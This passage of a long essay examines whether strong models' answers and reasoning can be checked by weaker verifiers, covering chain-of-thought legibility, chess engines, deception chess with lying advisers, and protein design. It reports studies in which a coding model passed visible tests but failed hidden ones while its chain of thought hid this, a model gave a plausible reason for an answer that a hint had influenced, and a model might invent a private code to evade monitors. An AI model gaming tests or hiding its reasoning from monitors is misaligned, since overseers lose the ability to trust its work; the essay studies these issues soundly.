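| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 | 28 seconds |
| KenKen (number grids with sums) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |

Astra remains weak at the grid puzzles, in which a solver typically tries an entry, works out what follows and backtracks if there is a contradiction. One would expect this weakness if the model is limited by how many steps it must do in sequence. Competition problems take people much longer, but a model that recognises the type of problem may need only a few sequential steps. How long a problem takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has to write out its solution. Subramani likewise notes that Astra fails some linked questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

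OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. It cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute that suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the time horizon.

### The fewest tokens a problem needs

The *token complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of tokens a given model needs to solve it. Serial depth gives a lower limit. If the problem needs $N$ operations in sequence and the model can do at most $D$ of them per token, the model must produce at least $N/D$ tokens. The practical minimum is usually much higher, because models use little of their depth.

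Suppose a question requires twelve lookups, each depending on the last. A model that can reliably do two at a time has to write down at least five intermediate results before the answer, while a model that can do four at a time needs to write down only two. The second solution gives a verifier fewer results to check, with twice as many lookups between them. A verifier that can do only two lookups at a time would have to work out the missing results itself. Better solvers will therefore tend to leave larger gaps in their solutions, unless training or instructions make them write more than they need.

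Tokens can also help a model without recording any of its steps. In the Astra study, researchers added a meaningless count ("1, 2, 3, ...") after each question. Adding 500 numbers raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points from 77%, though the model still wrote no reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, the extra tokens do not lengthen the unread path much, but each gives the model another place to do calculations in parallel. The gain was under four points on graduate-level science questions, and on one set of numerical questions even ten extra numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

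### Written but unreadable

A model can also write its steps in a form that the verifier cannot read, sometimes only because the text is terse. In one example from the system card, one-third of particles with a Lorentz factor (a measure of how close their speed is to that of light) of about 20 reach a wall. The task is to find the Lorentz factor at which two-thirds would reach it. Sol's text ends with the line "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". A physicist can work out that this formula follows because, at these speeds, the logarithm of the survival rate is inversely proportional to the Lorentz factor. Someone who doesn't know this can confirm the arithmetic but not the formula. Sol had also been instructed to alternate capital and small letters, which may be why it used so few words.

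Models also invent notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar computer games as logical statements while playing them, and developed its own shorthand. A verifier can learn a shorthand if the symbols keep their meanings and the model defines them somewhere.

Other text appears to make no sense. Jose's 2025 study of illegible chains of thought examined 14 reasoning models and found that legibility got worse on harder questions. To test whether the unreadable parts helped, Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts, and accuracy fell by 53%. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others.

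These two results are compatible. The strange passages may hold intermediate results in a private notation, or they may give the model more tokens in which to calculate, as the counting did for Astra. Deleting them removes both, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which one the model needed. A better test would replace the unreadable passages with the same number of meaningless tokens. If accuracy didn't drop, the missing steps would be inside the model, and a verifier would gain nothing by decoding the original text.

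Astra's chains of thought seem more likely to omit steps than to garble them. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. At most lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with Sol's. OpenAI traced most of the difference to shorter text that left out the relevant evidence, including more chains that were empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed in several tests when Astra wrote more, but not in two, because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do necessary reasoning inside text about an unrelated subject.

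### Training a model to write more of it down

Developers can shorten a model's chain of thought to save money, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how this affects a reader's ability to follow it. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions with less text. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contained all the needed reasoning) and legibility (whether a person could follow it unaided). The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics.

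They then trained the model to make its chain of thought more informative about what it would output. For a problem $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

where $\pi(o\mid x,z)$ is the probability the model gives to an output after reading a chain of thought, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the less informative chains, and a penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without that penalty, it could more easily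 raise its reward by inventing a private code.

On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The gains do not seem to come from longer text alone. Anwar and colleagues also trained a smaller coding model whose programs often passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, without its chain of thought mentioning this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 1.4% of such cases before the training and 37.4% after it. When they instead rewarded the model for writing more, its text reached about the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9%.

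The reward does not require steps, however, because a chain of thought that only states the answer predicts a one-word output perfectly. Coverage improved in the experiment with shortened text, so the training did more than make the model state its answers earlier. But GPT-5.6 Luna rated the coverage, and it may fill in steps that a person would need to see.

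## Can a chess engine's move be explained to a weaker player?

A chess engine outputs a move, an estimate of who is winning, and usually the moves it predicts will follow, but no chain of thought. Anyone can test the move by playing on from it, and top players haven't been able to beat the best engines since the early 2000s. A club player therefore has good reason to trust a move by Stockfish, the highest-rated engine. Understanding the move is harder, because the player has to see why the other moves are worse.

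### Searching ahead and judging at a glance

Engines get their strength from search and neural networks. To search, an engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could calculate 200 million moves a second, according to *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024).

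A search is hard to explain because justifying a move requires showing that every reply fails. Suppose White can force checkmate in four moves, and Black has 30 legal replies each time. White needs only one good move in each position, but a full demonstration still has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines. If every White move is a check that leaves Black a single legal reply, there is only one line, and a beginner can play through it. Many strong moves are less forcing and leave the opponent several replies. The one line that an engine displays then covers only some of them, and a player who would have replied differently has to consult the engine again.

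A neural network can choose a move without examining the moves that might follow. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to predict how Stockfish 16 would rate each move. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Because it doesn't search, it has only its internal numbers and no lines of play to show a weaker player.

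DeepMind's network did not fully match Stockfish, and the paper claims grandmaster strength only in games against people. It also reports that the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero, are stronger without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of these networks, BT4. Using a single pass through the network per move, BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100. A lot of chess skill evidently fits into a fairly short unread computation, since BT4 has only 15 layers. By the formula that Sheffield and colleagues give for standard transformers, its opaque serial depth is about 15 × (40 + 6 + 17) = 945, roughly a fifth of the figure for the 60-layer language model above.

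Search still adds strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale for computers that is not comparable with Lichess's. Both engines now combine search with a network, which Stockfish added in 2020. To explain one of their moves fully, you would have to cover a great many positions and say why the network rates each of them as it does.

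Sometimes the network's evaluation is easier to explain than that of an engine that relies on search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which its network finds the only move that draws. The move sets up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break into. A person can understand the move once someone points out the fortress. An engine that relies on search may keep reporting an advantage for the stronger side, because none of the lines it can search ends in a draw.

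*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human concepts out of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a weaker match in the deeper layers of a network with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or the network may have already used the human ones and no longer store them. An explanation such as "White controls the centre" may therefore be true without being the reason for the move.

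### Perfect play without a plan

For positions with few pieces, *endgame tables* give the result of perfect play, so nobody has to rely on an engine's estimate. To build one, a program starts from every possible checkmate with the given pieces and works backwards. A position is a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Positions that fit neither description are draws. The program also records how many moves each win takes.

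These wins can take hundreds of moves. *Eight-piece tablebases* gives the records as 243 moves with six pieces on the board, counting the kings, and 517 with seven. In May 2022, Marc Bourzutschky reported an eight-piece position that takes 584, in which White has a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a queen and a pawn. All three figures count the moves until checkmate or a winning ending with fewer pieces. Earlier records had roughly doubled with each added piece, which suggested about a thousand moves for eight, but 584 is only 13% more than 517. A longer win may still turn up, because the eight-piece tables are incomplete. The part that Lichess announced for public use in *Op1* already takes up 63 tebibytes.

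Anyone with the table can check a single step of the 584-move win by confirming that the recommended move leads to a position listed as closer to the end, whatever Black replies. Someone could check every move this way and still not know what White was trying to achieve at move 200, because the table shows only that each move brings the end closer. Nobody has ruled out a short plan. The table gives the win with the fewest moves, and a slower win might be easier to describe.

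People have found usable rules for some shorter endings. With a queen against a rook, the longest wins take a little over 30 moves. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of endgame tables, built one for this ending in the 1970s. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* recounts that the grandmaster Walter Browne was challenged to beat the table's perfect defence within 50 moves. He failed, but after studying the ending he tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

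Much of what a player needs here is a target position. The white king is on c6 and the queen on a5, with the black king on b8 and the rook on b7. Every Black move soon loses the rook or allows checkmate. If it is White's turn, the queen can check on e5 and then a1 before returning to a5, which leaves the same position with Black to move. François-André Philidor published this idea in the eighteenth century. The tables added good ways to reach such positions against defences that people had not considered. In the early 1990s, the grandmaster and mathematician John Nunn went through Thompson's tables for this and other endings for books such as *Secrets of Rook Endings* and *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*. He looked especially for positions in which whoever has to move is worse off, and built practical advice around them. A player who follows such advice still wins, though usually in more moves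 than the table's solution takes.

### The human window

Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for programs whose balance of storage and computation suits people, as *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) explains. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces the term to a 1982 work in which Michie started from the limits of the brain's memory and speed of calculation. Endgame tables fall outside the window because they need far too much memory, though almost no calculation, and brute-force search falls outside because it stores little but calculates more than anyone could. Philidor's rule falls inside because a person needs to remember only one pattern and calculate a few moves.

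Michie also proposed a stricter standard for machine learning. A "strong" system has to state what it has learned in a form people can understand, and an "ultra-strong" one has to teach it well enough that people perform better than they would by studying the examples alone. Researchers can therefore measure whether an explanation works by testing people after they receive it.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) ran such a test with simple two-person games. Some people taught themselves, while others received symbolic rules that a program had learned. The paper defines a "cognitive window" with two bounds. If learning a rule means searching through more possibilities than working memory can hold, the rule should do harm. If applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem with less background knowledge, the rule should not help. In noughts and crosses,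 "make two threats at once" is quick to apply and saves a lot of calculation, whereas a rule that lists an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, doesn't save any.

As predicted, learners given rules inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, and learners given rules outside it did significantly worse. A correct explanation can therefore leave a weak verifier worse off than no explanation. However, the games were far simpler than chess, so the experiment does not show where the window lies for an expert. The 2022 paper found that people understood more when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. This fits the fifty-digit prime example, in which a few pages of number theory made a short certificate usable.

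### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network like AlphaZero's supplies no symbolic rules to teach. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for its concepts directly in the network's internal numbers and then taught them through examples. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. In a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a best continuation and some clearly worse ones. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's internal state at step $t$ of the best continuation and $z_t^{-}$ its state at the same step of a worse one. The concept is the simplest direction $v$ that separates them:

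$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

In practice, the inequality needs some margin, since otherwise $v=0$ would satisfy it. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours directions that use few of the network's units. For example, if the best line makes White's pieces steadily more active, $v$ might measure activity. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

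Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so two filters followed.

- *Teachability.* The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it on examples of one concept and tested it on new ones, with training on random positions as a comparison. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
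- *Novelty.* The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

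| Grandmaster | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% right to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. Chance alone would still not easily produce a gain this large, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

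The cause of the gain is less clear. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions and then took the same final test. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, the players may simply have learned to distrust natural moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already look for surprising ideas routinely. They also call the study a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The experiment with a neural-network student did include a control, and the student learned less from random positions. A similar comparison with people would show whether the grandmasters had learned particular concepts.

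In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. Later in AlphaZero's main line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weak. Without the pawn there, White would be losing. This explanation of the move is short and checkable, but the concept behind the puzzle is harder to explain. The researchers write that it "seems to exploit tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses", which would hardly help anyone choose a move. They acknowledge that it is not clear exactly what the concept's examples have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned to apply it even though nobody can yet put it into words.

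### What Go players learned from machines

Go offers evidence from many more players. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and professionals could study its moves but had to guess at the reasons. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, showed its candidate moves, its estimated chance of winning after each, and the continuation it predicted.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. By Leela Zero's estimate, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's own choice. This gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release. Players doing military service, who had little access to the programs, showed no such improvement. Shin and colleagues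 concluded that people learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that explanation, and the data are also consistent with others. Leela Zero showed its analysis, but it also let players ask about any position as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo had left only a limited set of games. The analysis gave a win probability and an expected continuation, which can show a player that a move is better without showing why. Comparison with the soldiers is a good way to judge the effect of access to the program as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of the analysis from that of unlimited practice.

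The improvement also came almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. Openings recur from game to game, so a player can memorise the program's preferences. Moves 51 to 140, where positions rarely repeat, got no better. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found more signs of memorisation in nearly 70,000 professional games. One opening sequence that had hardly appeared before 2017 became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of those played. The share of the four most common sequences rose from around 8–13% to 37%. Players spent less time on these openings and more on the later stages of the game.

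The strongest tenth of professionals changed the most. By 2021 their ten favourite sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences they played, compared with 52.6% for the weakest tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their choices, it takes a top player to work out what a recommended move means and how to continue after it. A recommendation that a top professional can follow may therefore be too compressed for a weaker one.

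*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It found that decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived, and that the programs' innovations prompted players to develop new ideas of their own. In chess, Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that neural-network engines had not significantly changed the quality of the best players' moves. Those players had already practised with very strong engines for two decades, so there may have been less left to learn.

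### When the adviser may be lying

A Go professional can assume that Leela Zero is trying to find the best move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues) proposed removing that assumption by training some chess programs to help a player and others to give deceptively bad advice, without telling the player which was which. Volunteers later tried a version with human advisers, which they called *deception chess*. A weak player faces a stronger computer opponent and consults three advisers who play better than either. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The game resembles debate, a method in which solvers argue before a weaker judge.

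The player won the first game. The organiser very roughly estimated the US Chess Federation ratings at 800 to 900 for the player, 1200 to 1300 for the computer and 1500 to 1600 for the advisers. After the game, the player gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves early on to win trust, and one of them had talked the player out of a poor queen move that the honest adviser recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win, but the player rejected it as suspicious because it looked like giving material away. The computer's mistakes also helped the player, so the win is not evidence that the player could tell good advice from bad.

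In the second game the gap was wider, because the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook with a knight, which let White take Black's queen on the next move. The honest adviser had called the capture a terrible blunder, but a liar recommended it, and the player was running out of time. The player also struggled with chess notation and hadn't realised there were two liars.

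The organiser ran only these two games, far too few to show how often honest advice wins. They do suggest that a very short refutation can fail. The case against the knight capture was one move long, and even a beginner with time to look at the board could have checked it. Longer arguments had less chance, because the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead with the beginner. They mostly fell back on general principles, which the liars could cite as easily as the honest adviser.

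## What can be checked when a model designs a protein?

The rules of chess fix what each move does, so a player who doubts an engine's move can play out the replies, but a biologist who doubts a protein design has no comparable rules to work through. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, each of which can be any of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it binds to and what it does. A designer has to choose a sequence that folds as intended and, in the most common kind of project, binds to a given target molecule. A chain of 100 residues has 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) possible sequences, so laboratories can try only a tiny fraction.

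### Many small forces

It is hard to justify a design by listing reasons, such as that one residue attracts another or that an oily patch stays away from water, because their effects are hard to add up accurately. A typical small protein is more stable folded than unfolded by only 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole, which is what remains after much larger effects nearly cancel. Suppose the folded chain has 200 contacts, and an expert's estimate for each is typically off by half a kilocalorie per mole. If the errors are independent, the total is off by about 0.5 × √200, or 7 kilocalories per mole. That is as large as the stability itself, so the conclusion could be wrong even if every estimate is nearly right.

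Early design programs added up estimated energies. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that their success rates were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, and attributes this partly to inaccurate energy estimates.

Current systems rely on scores that a network has learned. A protein language model, for example, learns to fill in missing residues in natural sequences. To rate a mutation, it compares the probability of the new residue with that of the original:

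$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{p(\text{new residue})}{p(\text{original residue})}.$$

Hou et al. (2026) explain that a score near zero suggests a mutation is harmless, while a strongly negative score suggests it is damaging. If the model gives the original residue a probability of 0.4 and the new one 0.004, the score is log(0.004/0.4), about −4.6. The score comes only from the network's arithmetic, which summarises patterns in a huge number of sequences. Some designs may have a short explanation in terms that biologists know, and nobody has shown otherwise. The length ratio for protein design is therefore unknown, and some designs may have no solution that a person could follow.

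### From backbone to laboratory

*ProteinMCP* describes the three computing steps that come before the laboratory test in a typical project. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) documents a large example in which two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, made every design decision for 16 targets.

1. *Backbone generation.* A network proposes the path of the chain through space, fitted against a chosen part of the target, without yet choosing the amino acids.
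2. *Sequence design.* A second network, often a version of ProteinMPNN, picks amino acids that should fold into that backbone.
3. *Structure prediction as a filter.* A third network, such as AlphaFold, predicts from the sequence how the design and the target fit together. Designers keep the design if the prediction is confident and matches the intended shape. Claude used three such predictors and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.
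4. *Laboratory test.* Two companies made the proteins. They fixed each design to a sensor, washed the target over it at increasing concentrations, and recorded how much stuck.

| Step | What a non-expert can check | What an expert can check | What an assay can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | That the chain touches the chosen site in a picture | That no atoms collide and the site matters biologically | Nothing yet, because a backbone needs a sequence before anyone can make it |
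| Sequence | Its length and its similarity to known proteins | Warning signs, such as a charged residue buried in an oily core | Whether cells can make it and whether it stays dissolved |
| Predicted structure | That the scores pass the stated thresholds | That the contacts look plausible | The real shape, if someone determines it experimentally |
| Binding | The laboratory's verdict | That the recorded curves look like real binding | Whether and how tightly the design binds in the test |

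An expert can reject a design with an obvious fault, but most designs that look sound still fail. Of the 1,320 designs that Claude delivered for the 15 targets with usable measurements, 966 did not bind, although the testing company Adaptyv Bio reports that its system produced the protein for 95% of the designs.

### How often designs bind

The other 354 designs bound, a success rate of 27%. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives 10–15% as the typical rate for current projects. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets, and 49% of the designs it ranked first bound. Results varied widely by target. For TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, while for maltose-binding protein none of 90 did.

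In 2025, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* introduced Chai-2, which designed 20 antibodies or nanobodies (smaller relatives of antibodies) for each of 52 targets. About 16% bound, and half the targets got at least one binder. For miniproteins, which are easier to design, the rate was 68%. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports success rates of up to 63.5% in a screen of over a million candidates for 133 targets. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because *ProtDBench* (2026) found that the choice of filter and the definition of success both change how methods compare. On RBX1, a target that Adaptyv Bio had also used in an open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries, but Claude's reading list included the competition's results.

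Computer filters are useful but far from reliable. A common measure is average precision, which is 1 if every binder ranks above every non-binder and roughly equals the success rate if the order is random. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,766 tested designs. On 3,532 of these, of which 11% bound, Shanehsazzadeh found an average precision of 0.55 for AlphaFold3 and 0.66 for a combination of three newer predictors. On Claude's designs, the same combination reached 0.52, against 0.31 by chance. Claude's designs had already passed the filter, so their scores differed less and were less informative.

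The scores were little help in predicting which targets would fail. The three worst targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while VEGF-A, for which 54 of 90 designs bound, had a median of 0.72. Other projects have had similar trouble. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, AlphaFold2 gave high confidence to a first round of designs that then did poorly in the laboratory.

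Claude also had written criteria for ranking its designs, such as the quality of the contacts, and a person could read and discuss these criteria. Its ranking had an average precision of 0.48, no better than the 0.52 for the score alone. This was a weak test of the criteria, because Claude's ranking mostly followed the score.

### What a binding test leaves out

Even the outcome check needs some interpretation. The two companies agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. One company reported a design as a weak binder, but its signal jumped up and down in a square step instead of curving as it does when molecules gradually attach. Shanehsazzadeh counted it as a non-binder, which required looking at the signal as well as the company's verdict.

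A positive result shows that a design sticks to the target under the test conditions. Nobody determined the structures of Claude's designs or tested whether they did anything useful once bound. A design can pass such a test for the wrong reason. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes one that bound the intended site in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold3, released later, would have rejected it. A design can also clump with copies of itself, and in *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* such clumping explained most of the failures. One of the companies checked for unwanted binding by testing designs for some targets against a single unrelated protein, but the human body makes many thousands. Checking for side effects, immune reactions and breakdown in the blood requires further tests in animals and eventually in people.

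Tests with mouse proteins show that a sensible explanation can fail outside the original assay. A design should be less likely to bind the mouse version of its target if the residues it touches are different in mice. Shanehsazzadeh counted those differences for each binder and found that 36% of binders with none also bound the mouse protein, compared with 52% of those with five or more. There was no significant trend within individual targets either. The mouse versions of TREM2 and PD-L1 are equally similar to the human ones, yet 68 of 69 TREM2 binders also bound the mouse protein and only 2 of 36 PD-L1 binders did. The explanation would therefore not have helped an expert choose designs for mouse experiments. The principle may still be sound, because the counts relied on predicted structures and the predicted contacts may be wrong.

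### Looking for reasons inside the network

Researchers have tried to recover the missing reasons from the networks' internal numbers, as others did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. They usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses one to turn the 320 numbers that a small protein model holds for each residue into 10,240 features, and looks for features that match local shapes. *PairSAE* (2026) applies the method to the kind of network that designers use as a filter.

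*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from ESMC, a large protein language model. GPT-5 wrote a biological description of each, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind, but a description may sound right without being accurate. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) applied a stricter test to features from a different layer of the same model. They labelled a feature only if it predicted the labelled property in new proteins better than features from an untrained autoencoder did. Only 21% passed. In their own model 14% passed, and most of those detected a family of natural proteins or a part that such a family shares. Features like these probably explain little about new designs, since 98% of Claude's designs had no close match among proteins of known structure.

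Lu and colleagues also tested which residues were relied on by RumiFold, a language model they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about function. For the human protein TMEM68, which they had kept out of its function training, the model gave a probability of 0.85 that the protein speeds up a chemical reaction. Erasing one of the 324 residues from the model's internal record lowered this to 0.65, while erasing any of 24 comparable residues made no difference. Laboratory experiments published in 2023 had identified the same residue as essential. But this was one selected protein, and across 369 enzymes, erasing the known active sites changed the answer much less than erasing the residues the model attended to most. The residues a biologist would cite to explain an answer are therefore often not the ones that most affect it.

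### Does writing reasons cost accuracy?

Some systems explain their conclusions about proteins in text. In one example, Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* identified a protein resembling an enzyme as a scaffold, because three residues in its active site had changed. The model's attention had concentrated on those three residues. But BioReason-Pro also receives function predictions from another model, and when Lu and colleagues scored both, BioReason-Pro got 0.655 and the predictions alone got 0.662, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The explanations in *Beyond Static Structures* (2026) also start from functions predicted by another part of the system.

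Lu and colleagues came closest to measuring a legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it has to show its reasoning. They had RumiFold predict the functions of 3,726 proteins, and its score fell from 0.682 to 0.624 when it first had to state which residues mattered. The score fell just as much when the researchers moved the stated residues to random positions or substituted statements about another protein, so the model was evidently reacting to the presence of the text and not to its content. The statements were not real explanations either, since the model repeated the same statement 93% of the time after the researchers erased the residues it had cited.

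More reasoning can also help. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to predict the next residue at 136 points in natural proteins. It got 25% right at low reasoning effort and 41% at high effort, though an earlier study had found no gain from reasoning. The researchers couldn't see the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how making it legible would affect accuracy.

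The reasons the model did give could be persuasive and wrong. Mungall and Joachimiak changed single residues that enzymes need to work, and Fable usually detected the change, classifying only 3 of 58 altered enzymes as active. But in one enzyme, Fable had identified residue 318 as essential, and after they replaced it, Fable assigned the same role to residue 317 and still classified the enzyme as active. Nobody tested the altered enzyme, but a reader who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect the switch.

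For design itself, no one has measured how much accuracy a model loses when it must give written reasons. In *Proteo-R1* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model reasons in text about which residues should anchor an antibody to its target. A separate network then designs the rest. It receives the chosen residues and some of the language model's internal numbers, but not the text. A person can inspect the choice of anchors, but most of the design remains unexplained. *AgentPLM* (2026) reports worse designs without what it calls reasoning-augmented decoding, but that comparison removed the model's access to outside tools. A direct test would give two versions of one system the same amount of computing, require only one to justify its designs to an expert, and compare how many of each version's designs bind.

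### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a network at Google on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network correctly identified the man's about 97% of the time, something no eye doctor could do. Anyone could check the answer against the patient's record, but ophthalmologists didn't know which features of the photographs the network had used.

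Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, trained a similar network and used images highlighting the regions it relied on to list 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine appeared in a second set of photographs, and five of those appeared again in a third. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy had been at chance level and improved substantially. The network may also have used differences beyond these five.

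This worked because people could measure each proposed difference in photographs that already existed. The count of mouse differences was a similar test on proteins the companies had already made, and the proposed explanation failed it. Testing a new idea about why designs bind will often require making new proteins.

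## How much of a machine-found proof's length is needed?

A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof on a computer, whereas biologists often have to make new proteins to test an explanation. A theorem can therefore be certain even when its proof is far too long for anyone to read. The theorem may need a proof that long, or the machine may have written it wastefully. Mathematicians could estimate the waste in a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a rewrite five days later proved the same theorems in less than a hundredth of the space.

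### Seventeen million lines and no paper

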